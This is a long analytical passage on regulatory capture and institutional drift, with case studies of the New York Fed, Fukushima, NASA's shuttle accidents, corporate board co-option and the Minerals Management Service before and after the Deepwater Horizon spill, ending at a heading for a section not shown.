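In the late spring of 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to study its supervision of systemic risk, according to Beim's testimony to the Senate (2014). Beim's internal report said that a number of people thought supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

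The report is useful because the criticism came from the Fed's own staff, but they were looking back after a disaster, and the remark about capture was one person's impression. Beim also described the institution as too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. Supervisors who are afraid to raise an awkward finding with their own managers will look deferential to banks even if they have no sympathy for the banks. Encouraging dissent would help these supervisors more than reducing their contact with bankers.

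The problem may have outlasted the report. Carmen Segarra, who joined the New York Fed as an examiner after the crisis, secretly recorded her colleagues. ProMarket reports that on one recording her supervisor tried to talk her out of her conclusion that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed dismissed her, and she sued. Dudley told the Senate in 2014 that the largest banks had more than doubled their core capital since 2009, largely because of the Fed's new rules and stress tests. An agency can impose stricter rules while its examiners remain reluctant to argue with a bank, so both accounts can be true.

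### Fukushima, and whether culture is an excuse

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the electricity companies had captured their regulators.

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. The agency also knew that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had taken no precautions, but it gave the company no specific instructions. In the 1990s a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided that operators did not need to plan for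 a long power failure, and then asked the operators to write the justification.

These findings are strong evidence of capture but weaker evidence that culture caused it. The commission also stressed that the companies had much more expertise than the regulators, and that both sides wanted to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits. Retired ministry officials also often took jobs with power companies.

In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa blamed Japanese habits such as a reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have acted the same way. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the Financial Times that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. The Onagawa plant, which belonged to a different company with the same national culture and regulator, supports his objection. It was closer to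 the earthquake's epicentre, but its builders had put it on higher ground and it shut down safely.

This objection applies less to Kwak's account, because it concerns particular officials and their contacts, not a national character. But any inquiry that blames only "a culture of deference" can let people off too lightly. It should also establish who knew about the danger, who had the power to order a remedy and who chose not to. Culture may help explain why several officials made the same bad choice without excusing them.

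### Telling cultural capture from sincere ideology

Kwak admitted that it is difficult to tell cultural capture from ideology. It is especially difficult in bank regulation, because presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed some officials who already wanted to relax the rules.

Written records occasionally provide evidence of cultural capture. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses the SEC's case against Goldman Sachs over Abacus, a mortgage investment that Goldman had sold before the crash. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives, but colleagues opposed him. One of them, who led the team investigating such investments, described defendants in an email as good people who had done one bad thing. Kwak calls this a smoking gun, though he accepts that the SEC might have lost the broader case. The email shows that someone involved in the decision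 sympathized with the defendants, but not that his sympathy changed what he decided.

Controlled comparisons would give more convincing evidence of cultural capture. If an official's beliefs alone explain her decisions, she should respond in the same way to the same argument whoever makes it. An agency could test this by giving supervisors identical practice cases and randomly varying whether the application comes from a famous bank or an obscure one. Both banks would need the same track record in the case files, since a regulator may have good reason to trust a firm she knows well. Kwak doubts that such experiments are practical for regulatory policy. He is probably right about major rules, but routine decisions and training exercises would be easier to test.

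An agency could also record its supervisors' views when they join, randomly assign some to work inside banks, and ask all of them again two years later. If only those inside banks had become more lenient, their initial ideology could not explain the difference. The cause might still be something true they learned about how banks work, rather than cultural capture.

In some decisions, an industry's interests conflict with the ideology that usually serves them. A sincere believer in free markets should dislike bank rescues and rules that keep out new competitors as much as she dislikes limits on lending. If she sides with the banks on all three, her ideology is a poor explanation for her positions, although a sincere believer might still make an exception for a rescue in a panic.

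None of these comparisons would detect an influence that came before the job. A student who chose free-market economics because the most admired people in finance believed in it would arrive at the agency with settled views, which would not need to change there.

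## How appointments, departures and habit shift a guardian's standards

A guardian body can start to approve what it used to refuse even if nobody has bribed, misled or befriended its members. The public may stop watching, cautious members may leave, or those who stay may get used to things that once alarmed them. These changes are drift, and they count as capture only if the industry causes them.

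### Bernstein's life cycle

The political scientist Marver Bernstein's classic account, *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), divides an agency's life into gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Reformers campaign, often for many years, until Congress creates a commission. The young commission is keen but inexperienced, and the firms fight it hard. Its supporters think they have won and turn to other causes. As it matures, the commission settles into routine and avoids conflict with the firms, since almost no one else is now paying attention. In old age it mostly protects them. John Kenneth Galbraith wrote in the same year that after ten or fifteen years most regulatory bodies become "either an arm of the industry they are regulating or senile". ISHN's *Could it be OSHA senile at 38?* later applied his remark to the US workplace safety agency.

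Some of the early history fits Bernstein's account. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, points out that railroad charges for short journeys fell after Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, which helped the farmers who had campaigned for it. The evidence that the commission protected established carriers from truckers comes from the 1920s and 1930s. Similarly, air fares on routes that the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated were about the same as on comparable unregulated routes in the late 1940s, and a gap appeared only a decade later. This timing fits Bernstein's account better than it fits the view that industries design their own regulators, which economists had used both cases to support.

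Weingast nevertheless had two objections to the life cycle. First, agencies sometimes recover, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it returned to antitrust and consumer protection after years of shielding small businesses from competition. Second, Bernstein wrote of a "hardening of the arteries" but never specified what causes it. Martimort's model of repeated dealings, described earlier, offers one possible cause. Weingast also proposed that politicians reward an agency for serving the general public only while voters care about the issue when choosing candidates. When voters lose interest, the industry is the only group left for the agency to please, but the agency can recover if voters start to care again.

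He tested this on the budgets of agencies in five areas of regulation. He reasoned that serving scattered consumers costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so the agency's budget should show whom Congress wants it to serve. His model fitted better than its rivals in four areas, but no theory explained the Food and Drug Administration's budget. He called the results tentative. Congress can also raise a budget for many other reasons.

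In *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, Meier and Plumlee (1978) followed eight agencies over their whole lives and found that they did not necessarily lose political support, become more rigid or become more captured as they aged. Eight agencies are too few to show that decay is rare, but the result counts against the idea that it is inevitable. According to Wallach, the historian William Novak also disputes the theory's historical claims, arguing that the founders of the early commissions worried a great deal about private influence and were not naive about institutional design.

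Bernstein himself became more cautious about claims that industries capture their regulators. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), he wrote that this belief owed some of its credibility to repetition and that in-depth studies were rare. He also thought that regulators and firms tend to agree more closely about safety than about prices, because no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor. That agreement may be sincere, but it leaves few open disputes from which outsiders could learn that a standard was slipping.

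An agency's age is a poor guide to whether it has drifted. Public attention is probably a better guide, though a safety body that does its job well tends to lose that attention. *Strange Bedfellows* (1998) recounts that reformers in the 1960s and 1970s knew Bernstein's theory that agencies drift as they age, and tried to protect new bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency from it. If they partly succeeded, his warning helped make the theory less accurate.

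### When cautious members leave first

A body can also change through ordinary turnover. Suppose 80% of a large safety board's members are cautious. Each year 30% of the cautious members leave, perhaps because they are tired of losing arguments or do not want to share responsibility for decisions they think wrong. Only 10% of the others leave. Whoever fills the vacancies favours neither kind and chooses from a pool in which 30% of candidates are cautious.

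Let s be the cautious share this year. Of the cautious members, 0.7s stay. The vacancies are 0.3s + 0.1(1 − s), and 30% of them go to cautious people. Next year's share is therefore

s' = 0.7s + 0.3 × [0.3s + 0.1(1 − s)] = 0.76s + 0.03

The share falls from 80% to 64% after one year, 51% after two and 42% after three. It eventually approaches 12.5%, below the 30% in the pool the members come from.

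This decline has two causes. First, average replacements would dilute an unusually cautious board even if all members left at the same rate. If 10% left each year, the cautious share would fall from 80% to 66% after three years and eventually approach 30%. Second, cautious members leave faster than the others, which accounts for the rest of the decline. To keep the share at 80% despite this, 92% of new members would have to be cautious.

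A cautious guardian would block the product in the earlier decision rule, and a neutral one would approve it. If the board voted on that product by majority, it would block it for the first two years and approve it in the third, although no member had changed their mind.

The figures are invented. Cautious people may stay longer than others if they are more committed to the work, and their share could then hold steady or grow. A body can check which is happening by comparing the voting records of members who left with those of members who stayed. The executive can also cause the same decline by dismissing cautious members, which is one reason dismissals and appointments at AI companies attract attention.

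### Directors chosen under the chief executive

The example assumed that whoever filled the vacancies was indifferent to caution, but the person under supervision often has a say in the choice. Co-option means filling an overseeing body with people chosen during the tenure of the executive they oversee. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured it as the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. US chief executives do not formally appoint directors, but they at least approve the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always elect everyone on it.

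Coles and colleagues studied companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of directors had joined under the current chief executive. They compared boards with average co-option to boards one standard deviation (32 percentage points) higher:

- The link between poor share performance and the chief executive's dismissal was about two-thirds weaker.
- The chief executive's pay was 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year, and no more dependent on performance.
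- Capital investment was 3% higher, which may or may not have been good for shareholders.

Directors' formal independence explained little about dismissals or pay. About 69% of directors were independent in the usual sense, with no job at the company and no other recognised ties to it. But even independent directors were associated with weak monitoring if they had joined under the chief executive. Only those already on the board when the chief executive arrived were associated with stronger monitoring.

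The proportion of independent directors stayed at about 69% however long the chief executive had been in office, because new independent directors replaced the old ones. If a company published only this figure, its board would seem unchanged even as the chief executive's influence over it grew. If a five-member safety committee replaced one original member a year under the same executive, most of its members would have been chosen during that executive's tenure after three years, though all five could still be formally independent.

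A powerful chief executive might cause both the co-option and the weak monitoring. To test for this, Coles and colleagues used stock exchange rules of 2002 that required most directors to be independent. Companies that fell short added new independent directors, which increased co-option. In this test, the effect on pay remained strong, the effect on dismissals was weaker but still visible, and the effect on investment was no longer distinguishable from zero. The measure of dismissal was crude because it counted any departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal. Directors who have seen a chief executive succeed for years may also have good reason to forgive a bad year, though the researchers controlled for time in office.

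*Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes how later studies disagree about whether co-option harms companies. *The effect of co-opted directors on real earnings management* finds that managers with more co-opted boards change the company's business activities more to improve reported profits. *The bright side of co-opted boards* finds more innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. That protection may be valuable in a research programme, but a safety committee exists partly to make executives worry about taking risks.

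Members can also be close to an executive who had no part in choosing them. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, counted directors as fully independent only if they had no financial, family or social ties to the chief executive. By the usual definition, which ignores social ties, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% passed the stricter test. The boards that passed paid the chief executive less and linked pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

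Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, found higher pay where a director and the chief executive had a friend in common, but not where the two were friends themselves. They suggest that directors with visible ties are wary of causing outrage. But both kinds of tie were associated with fewer forced departures of chief executives, so visibility did not remove the effect of friendship altogether.

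### Getting used to warning signs

Habit can shift a guardian's standards even if nobody joins or leaves. The best-known account is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

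The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings that sealed the joints. When engineers found that gas had eroded a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they looked for the cause and ran tests. The tests indicated that a ring with even more damage would still seal, so they judged the risk acceptable. When erosion appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. In 1985 gas burned through a ring in one joint and damaged the backup ring behind it, but the flights continued.

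Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each time people examine an anomaly and accept it, it becomes part of what they consider normal, and they judge the next anomaly by that standard. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their organisation's rules, and no single step looked reckless to them.

This is dangerous because small increases in risk compound. Suppose a guardian refuses anything more than 20% riskier than the last case it accepted, and that it begins by accepting a risk of 0.4%. After four increases of 20%, each allowed by its rule, it accepts a risk of 0.83%. The cautious guardian in the earlier decision rule would have refused that risk at once, because its limit was 0.5%.

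Some of the steps may reflect honest learning, since tests sometimes show that an early fear was exaggerated. But the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found NASA's reasoning in this case faulty. NASA had argued that because gas had eroded only a third of an O-ring's radius, there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design did not allow for any erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong and that nobody understood the joint well enough to calculate a margin.

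The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that a failure of the joint could kill people. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against flying in such cold weather, so they had not come to see the danger as normal. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it, which the presidential commission concluded they did to accommodate a major customer.

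Vaughan's defenders can answer that the engineers' evidence about cold was incomplete, and that NASA's managers judged it by the standards they had applied to earlier flights. But habit seems a better explanation for the years of accepted damage than for the night before the launch, when managers with commercial and scheduling worries overruled alarmed engineers.

The Columbia accident provides some support for Vaughan's theory. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many flights, although the original requirements forbade it, and NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke Columbia's wing, and seven more people died. The investigators recognised the pattern from Challenger, but Vaughan helped to write their report, so it does not independently confirm her theory.

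### What a long period without accidents proves

People also grow less cautious because nothing has gone wrong. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

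0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%

If the managers' estimate of the risk was right, the chance of the shuttle's run of safe flights was almost 100%. The run was also likely if the engineers were right, so it did little to show whose estimate was better. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally plausible should still have given the engineers' a 44% chance of being right. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100 per flight with 95% confidence would have taken about 300 safe flights. The shuttle fleet eventually flew 135 missions and lost two orbiters.

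A safe record is also weak evidence of safety in conditions it does not include. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and Challenger took off at about 36°F.

The same problem can hide the effects of drift. Suppose that under a guardian's present standards a disaster happens once in 20 years on average. The chance of ten quiet years is about 61%. If the guardian takes those years as proof that its rules are too strict and relaxes them until the risk doubles, there is still a 37% chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. It may then count all 20 years as evidence for its new standards, although the first ten passed under the old ones. Critics accuse the regulators of offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill of this kind of complacency, among other things. *Political Learning from Rare Events* models a related difficulty for politicians, who must decide whether to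 close an agency when failures are rare and closure is hard to reverse.

A guardian can learn faster if it collects evidence from many places. Weingast gives the example of television sets. The United States had about 100 million in the 1970s, and around 100 blew up each year, some brands more often than others. No owner could have discovered this difference from experience, but anyone who pooled several years of reports could. Where there are only a few products or sites, the guardian has no such pool and must rely on near misses, which are more common than disasters. The eroded rings were near misses that provided much more information about the danger than the 24 safe landings did.

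## The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

Offshore drilling in US waters also had a long quiet period before its disaster. Federal offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil in the 35 years from 1975 to 2009, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the rig drilling it, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July.

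The apparently good safety record of offshore drilling depended on the measure used. The United States had the highest reported rate of deaths per hour worked in offshore oil and gas among its international peers, according to testimony quoted in the House Committee on Natural Resources' *Final Report of the President's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon* (2011). A regulator that tracked deaths instead of barrels spilled would have had an earlier warning.

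The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency with about 1,600 staff. Some of them had taken gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with the companies' employees, though the most notorious conduct took place in an office that did not regulate safety. *Captured by Disaster?* acknowledges that this conduct makes the MMS look at first like perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history.

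### One agency with three jobs

Companies that take oil from federal land or waters owe the government a royalty, a share of what they produce. Until 1982 the US Geological Survey collected royalties, and did so badly. A commission set up in 1981 accused the Survey of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and recommended a new agency staffed by finance professionals. James Watt, Ronald Reagan's first Interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in response. The agency collected royalties, leased offshore tracts to oil companies and regulated the safety of their drilling.

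The Washington Post's *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* blames Watt for creating a conflict by adding regulation to the revenue agency that the commission had wanted. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* shows that the plan had wide support at the time, and that hardly anyone objected to combining safety with leasing and revenue. Two agencies had previously shared the offshore work, and the House Appropriations Committee had complained of neglect, duplication and turf wars. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, wanted to combine even more functions.

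The revenue staff worked in Lakewood, Colorado, near Denver, far from most of the engineers and inspectors responsible for safety, who worked in Louisiana. The offshore branch that employed these engineers and inspectors also assessed where the oil was and leased out the tracts.

### Ten times the wells and the same number of inspectors

The number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, according to *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Gulf region had about 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities, nearly the same number of inspectors as in 1985. In February 2010 the Interior Department asked for money to hire six more. The staff had a political interest in blaming the Bush administration, but the memo also criticises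 the Obama administration, and later reviews confirmed the shortage of inspectors.

Two of those reviews drew on the same interviews with more than 140 employees. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) found that inspectors began and continued their jobs with no standard training, testing or certification. Engineers said that some companies phoned one district office after another until someone approved what they wanted, a practice the board called "engineer shopping".

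*A New Horizon* (2010), a report by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, found that requests to modify existing permits in the New Orleans district rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009. The district was receiving ten more requests a week than it could process and had a backlog of about 400. One engineer had too much work to attend training or take leave. Companies also pressed for faster answers. Of the 3,370 drilling permits that the Gulf region had approved since 2005, 20% included at least one departure, meaning permission to do something the regulations did not normally allow. Interviews suggested that engineers might be granting some departures without proper justification, particularly in deep water.

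The Inspector General found no evidence that overwork had led staff to approve applications improperly, and described them as dedicated and enthusiastic. This does not fit the popular picture of a corrupt agency, although staff interviewed about their own work will probably tell investigators more about overwork than about favours.

### Rules that left the details to the industry

A blowout preventer is a large stack of valves on top of a well. Its last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the hole. At Macondo the ram did not stop the flow. In July 2001 a report for the MMS had recommended that every deepwater preventer on the seabed have two of these rams. Another report, in December 2002, gave a "grim picture" of the chance that the blades would work in an emergency. The agency revised its drilling rules in 2003 but did not require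 a second ram, only that companies submit information showing that their existing ram could cut the pipe. An MMS engineer who reviewed drilling applications in New Orleans later testified that nobody had ever told him to look for this information.

The rules on cementing had a similar history. Cement fills the gap between a well's steel casing and the rock, and keeps oil and gas from rising through that gap. In June 2000 the MMS questioned whether companies' own judgement about cementing was good enough and asked for comments on better methods. A committee representing 70 offshore operators replied that it would support guidance but oppose detailed requirements. The final rule, in 2003, contained no detailed requirements, and the MMS said it would consider further action once a committee of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had finished its own guidelines.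 House investigators later criticised several of BP's cementing decisions at Macondo, including the one to skip a test of the cement's quality.

Other regulators use safety-management rules to govern how a company runs a dangerous operation as a whole, which rules about equipment and cement do not cover. The company must look for hazards, plan for them and check that its staff follow the plan. The MMS and the Petroleum Institute began developing such a system in the early 1990s, but it stayed voluntary. The agency began writing a rule in 2006, and its 2009 proposal would have made only four parts of the system compulsory. BP objected even to that, saying the voluntary programmes were working. The whole system became mandatory in October 2010, six months after the explosion.

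MMS regulations also neither required the negative-pressure test nor described how to do it, according to *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The test checks whether a sealed well will hold back oil and gas. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure in the surrounding rock, and then watches. If the seal is good, nothing flows in and the pressure stays down. On the Deepwater Horizon the pressure in the drill pipe rose again, which should have alarmed the crew, but they explained it away, relied on a reading from another pipe and declared the test a success. Merely requiring the test would have changed nothing, since the crew did perform it, but a written standard for passing it might have made a difference.

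The agency also underestimated how bad a spill could be. Its environmental review of the lease sale that included Macondo put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels, about a thousandth of what escaped. That figure was for a typical large spill, but the agency's assessments did not seriously consider the worst case. In 2003 it had excused most Gulf operators from describing a possible blowout in their exploration plans, and BP's plan for Macondo did not describe one. In the earlier decision rule, this is an error in H, the size of the harm. A guardian that underestimates H by a factor of a thousand will approve too much, even if it is cautious and has a good estimate of the probability.

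### Misconduct in Colorado and Louisiana

The Inspector General investigated two very different offices, and later accounts often merge them.

The first was the royalty-in-kind programme in the revenue branch near Denver. Some companies paid their royalties in oil instead of money, and a group of roughly 50 employees sold it. Their job was to trade with the industry, not to regulate it. In September 2008 the Inspector General reported on their behaviour in the first half of the decade. By Carrigan's count, 19 workers faced accusations, and nine of them had accepted industry gifts, including trips, parties and event tickets. Two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Some staff used drugs with people from the companies. At least one had an undisclosed second job.

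The second was the Lake Charles district office in Louisiana, which did inspect offshore platforms. The Inspector General's report on it appeared in May 2010, a month after the explosion, but covered conduct between 2000 and 2008. Inspectors had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips, and sports tickets from companies they oversaw. Two employees admitted using illegal drugs while they worked for the agency. Investigators found pornography and other inappropriate material in the email accounts of 13 employees. One inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company, which he then took.

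A confidential source also alleged that some inspectors let company staff fill in the inspection forms. Investigators reviewed 556 files but could not establish that anyone had falsified them. Gift-taking had fallen sharply after January 2007, when the agency dismissed a regional supervisor for accepting a gift from a drilling contractor.

"Obviously, we're all oil industry," the Lake Charles district manager told the investigators. Most of his inspectors had worked on the same platforms, and many had known the companies' staff since childhood. His remark is a very clear admission of the shared identity that researchers on cultural capture look for. But the New Orleans district oversaw the Macondo well, and the report did not compare the Lake Charles inspectors' decisions about companies that gave them gifts with their decisions about other companies.

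### The case for calling it capture

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill in May 2010, and it reported in January 2011. It traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also concluded that government oversight had been weak and that the people in charge of it needed political autonomy and more technical expertise.

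*Blame to go around*, in Safety+Health, quotes the Commission as writing that from its creation the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Royalties depend on drilling, and companies pay for leases because they expect to drill. The sale that included Macondo brought in a record $3.7 billion in high bids, and the Interior secretary said the agency had "won the championship".

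Randall Luthi, a former director of the MMS, joined the offshore industry's trade association about 14 months after he left the agency, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*. He replaced another former MMS director there. Brian, who led a watchdog group, accepted that Luthi might always have held the industry's views. The two moves show an opportunity for favours but are not evidence of a specific one.

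Warnings that the agency did not act on are better evidence than the careers of its staff. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) found, besides the problem with the shear rams, that the MMS had accepted a BP spill plan for the Gulf that listed walruses among the local wildlife. Nobody can have read that page carefully, but the reviewer could have been bribed, deferential or exhausted, and the mistake does not show which.

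### Carrigan's reply

Carrigan thinks most commentators gave the agency's internal conflict too much weight. He argues that the worst misconduct was in the revenue branch, a thousand miles from the engineers who regulated drilling. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* also reports from his research that the two branches had great trouble even sharing production data. If revenue collection had dominated regulation, he would expect the regulators to have served the collectors better.

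He thinks the stronger pressure came from outside the agency. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on new deepwater leases in much of the Gulf, and companies rushed to buy them. A 2006 law required the MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year. MMS staff testified on offshore regulation at 22 congressional hearings between 1982 and 1995, but at only one hearing on regulation between 1996 and 2009, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. From 1986 to 2009, the GAO wrote 34 reports on the agency's revenue work and seven on its offshore work.

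Public support for putting the environment ahead of economic growth also fell. In 1990 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that they would put the environment first. By early 2010, those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama defended his plan to expand offshore drilling by saying that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills".

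Carrigan's argument about distance works better for revenue than for leasing. The staff who leased tracts and those who regulated drilling belonged to the same branch, and when the department tried to separate them, it described their work as tightly interconnected. The Lake Charles report also poses a problem for his argument, because it concerned safety inspectors.

His evidence about politics is strong, but the politics was not independent of the industry. In 2001 the Petroleum Institute sent the Energy Department draft language for an executive order requiring agencies to report any harm their rules might do to energy supply. President Bush issued such an order two months later. If companies shaped the White House's requests, an agency that merely obeyed them could still have done what the companies wanted. The polls also didn't measure whether people wanted less safety on rigs, and someone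 who prefers growth to environmental protection may still expect a blowout preventer to work.

The Commission's view was closer to Carrigan's than many summaries suggest. In the passage quoted in Legal Planet's *plenty of blame to go around* (2011), it declined to blame the MMS alone. It said that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or been indifferent to efforts to tighten safety requirements and to pay for enough trained regulators.

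The historian Tyler Priest, who studies the offshore industry and worked as an analyst for the Commission, objects to the word "capture" for this agency. The word does suggest that an industry took over a once independent body. There is little sign that the MMS was ever independent, and its founders expected it to expand drilling as well as police it.

### What the evidence proves

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a definition of the public interest, a shift away from it, and industry action that plausibly caused the shift. The law on offshore drilling provides the definition by calling for rapid development subject to environmental safeguards, and for the safest available technology where this is economically feasible and worth the cost. The Minerals Management Service ignored repeated warnings about shear rams, which seems hard to reconcile with these requirements.

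The second requirement is more difficult. The agency loosened at least one rule when it excused most Gulf operators in 2003 from describing a possible blowout, but mostly it failed to tighten its rules as drilling moved into deeper water. A rule that suited shallow wells in 1985 could be much too weak for Macondo even if its text stayed the same. That fits drift better than capture, unless evidence shows that industry blocked tighter rules.

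The Minerals Management Service raised a concern about cementing, the operators opposed detailed requirements, and the agency accepted their argument. Industry also opposed the safety-management rule, which was long delayed. These are the best candidates for corrosive capture, but they do not prove it, because commenting on a proposed rule is lawful and the operators' argument was reasonable. Detailed rules can go out of date quickly, and a company that follows one may stop thinking about the hazard behind it.

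The gifts meet the test least well, although they did the most to persuade the public. The industry's conduct in Colorado was clear, but it involved no safety decision. Inspectors in Lake Charles made safety decisions, but nobody showed that the gifts changed them. The agency also had no negative-pressure rule, but there isn't even evidence that anyone lobbied against one.

Carrigan claims that politics, not industry, drove the agency, and that claim needs its own evidence. The laws and hearings show what politicians wanted from the MMS, but not that its engineers would have written a cementing rule if Congress had cared more. Still, the simplest explanation for most of the record is that the agency depended on the industry for expertise and nobody in power was asking it to be strict.

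### What an honest agency with the same budget would have done

Some of the MMS's failures would have happened on the budget Congress gave it even if every employee had been incorruptible.

| Failure | In an honest but underfunded agency |
|---|---|
| Too few inspectors, and a backlog of permits | Certain |
| No rule on negative-pressure tests | Likely, since writing one took expertise in deepwater drilling |
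| Nobody checked the evidence on shear rams | Possible, though telling reviewers to look for it costs little |
| No detailed rule on cementing | Possible, since an agency without experts has reason to defer to companies |
| No second shear ram | Less likely, since the agency already had the report recommending it |
| Safety management left voluntary for almost two decades | Less likely, since the industry's own standard was ready to adopt |
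| Gifts, and inspections of a future employer | No |

These are judgements, and the middle rows could move either way. Events after the explosion provide a rough check on them. Within six months the department had made safety management compulsory and issued a drilling rule that required negative-pressure tests. It could not have trained a new generation of engineers so quickly, so a shortage of expertise was not the only obstacle. Congress had approved $29 million in emergency funds, but the larger change was that for a few months hardly anyone in Washington would oppose a safety rule.

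More inspectors alone would probably not have prevented the blowout. They would have checked the rig against the existing rules, and several of the failures at Macondo broke no detailed rule.

### The split, and the reunion of 2026

On 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the department to divide the MMS. Its revenue branch became a separate office that October. In October 2011 the offshore branch split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled safety.

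Carrigan regards the split as largely symbolic. The revenue branch had always worked separately from the rest of the agency, so it needed little more than a new name. Leasing and safety staff stayed in the same New Orleans office and used the same computer system. Officials listed 49 ways the two bureaus would still depend on each other, and one told the GAO in 2012 that staff could "walk down the hall" to settle problems with the other bureau.

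New rules brought more change than the reorganisation did, but they came slowly once attention faded. MMS staff or their successors testified on regulation at 13 hearings in 2010 and three in 2012. By March 2011, Gallup's respondents favoured economic growth over environmental protection by a wider margin than before the spill. Regulators did not issue a rule requiring two shear rams on seabed blowout preventers until 2016, 15 years after the report that recommended them.

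Splitting the agency was evidently not enough to make the new safety bureau effective. In 2016 the GAO found that the bureau's continuing reorganisation had not fixed old weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement, and that it still relied on policies from before the disaster. The *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) from the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, argues for an independent regulator and raises concerns about the new bureau's structure and its drilling permits.

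In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would reunite the two bureaus. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum promised better coordination and the same safety standards, and the department expected faster permits, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). The offshore trade association that had hired the two former MMS directors welcomed the plan, saying two overlapping agencies caused delays and inconsistencies. Environmental groups called it a return to the agency's troubled past. The department promised "no regulatory rollbacks", according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*.

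On 8 July, Democrats in Congress asked the GAO to investigate whether the merger would remove the barrier between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Two days later, Burgum signed the order creating the combined body, the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Revenue collection stays in a separate office (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*, 2026).

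The merger therefore keeps safety apart from the job that produced the Denver scandal but reunites it with leasing, where the conflict was closer. *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the merger comes as the government prepares for 30 Gulf lease sales required by a recent law. If Carrigan is right that the split changed little in daily work, the reunion may change little too. But the split did give safety its own bureau and budget, and disputes between the leasing and safety bureaus could reach the Interior secretary, whereas the head of the merged bureau can now settle them before anyone outside hears of them.

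## Safeguards against capture and how well they have worked

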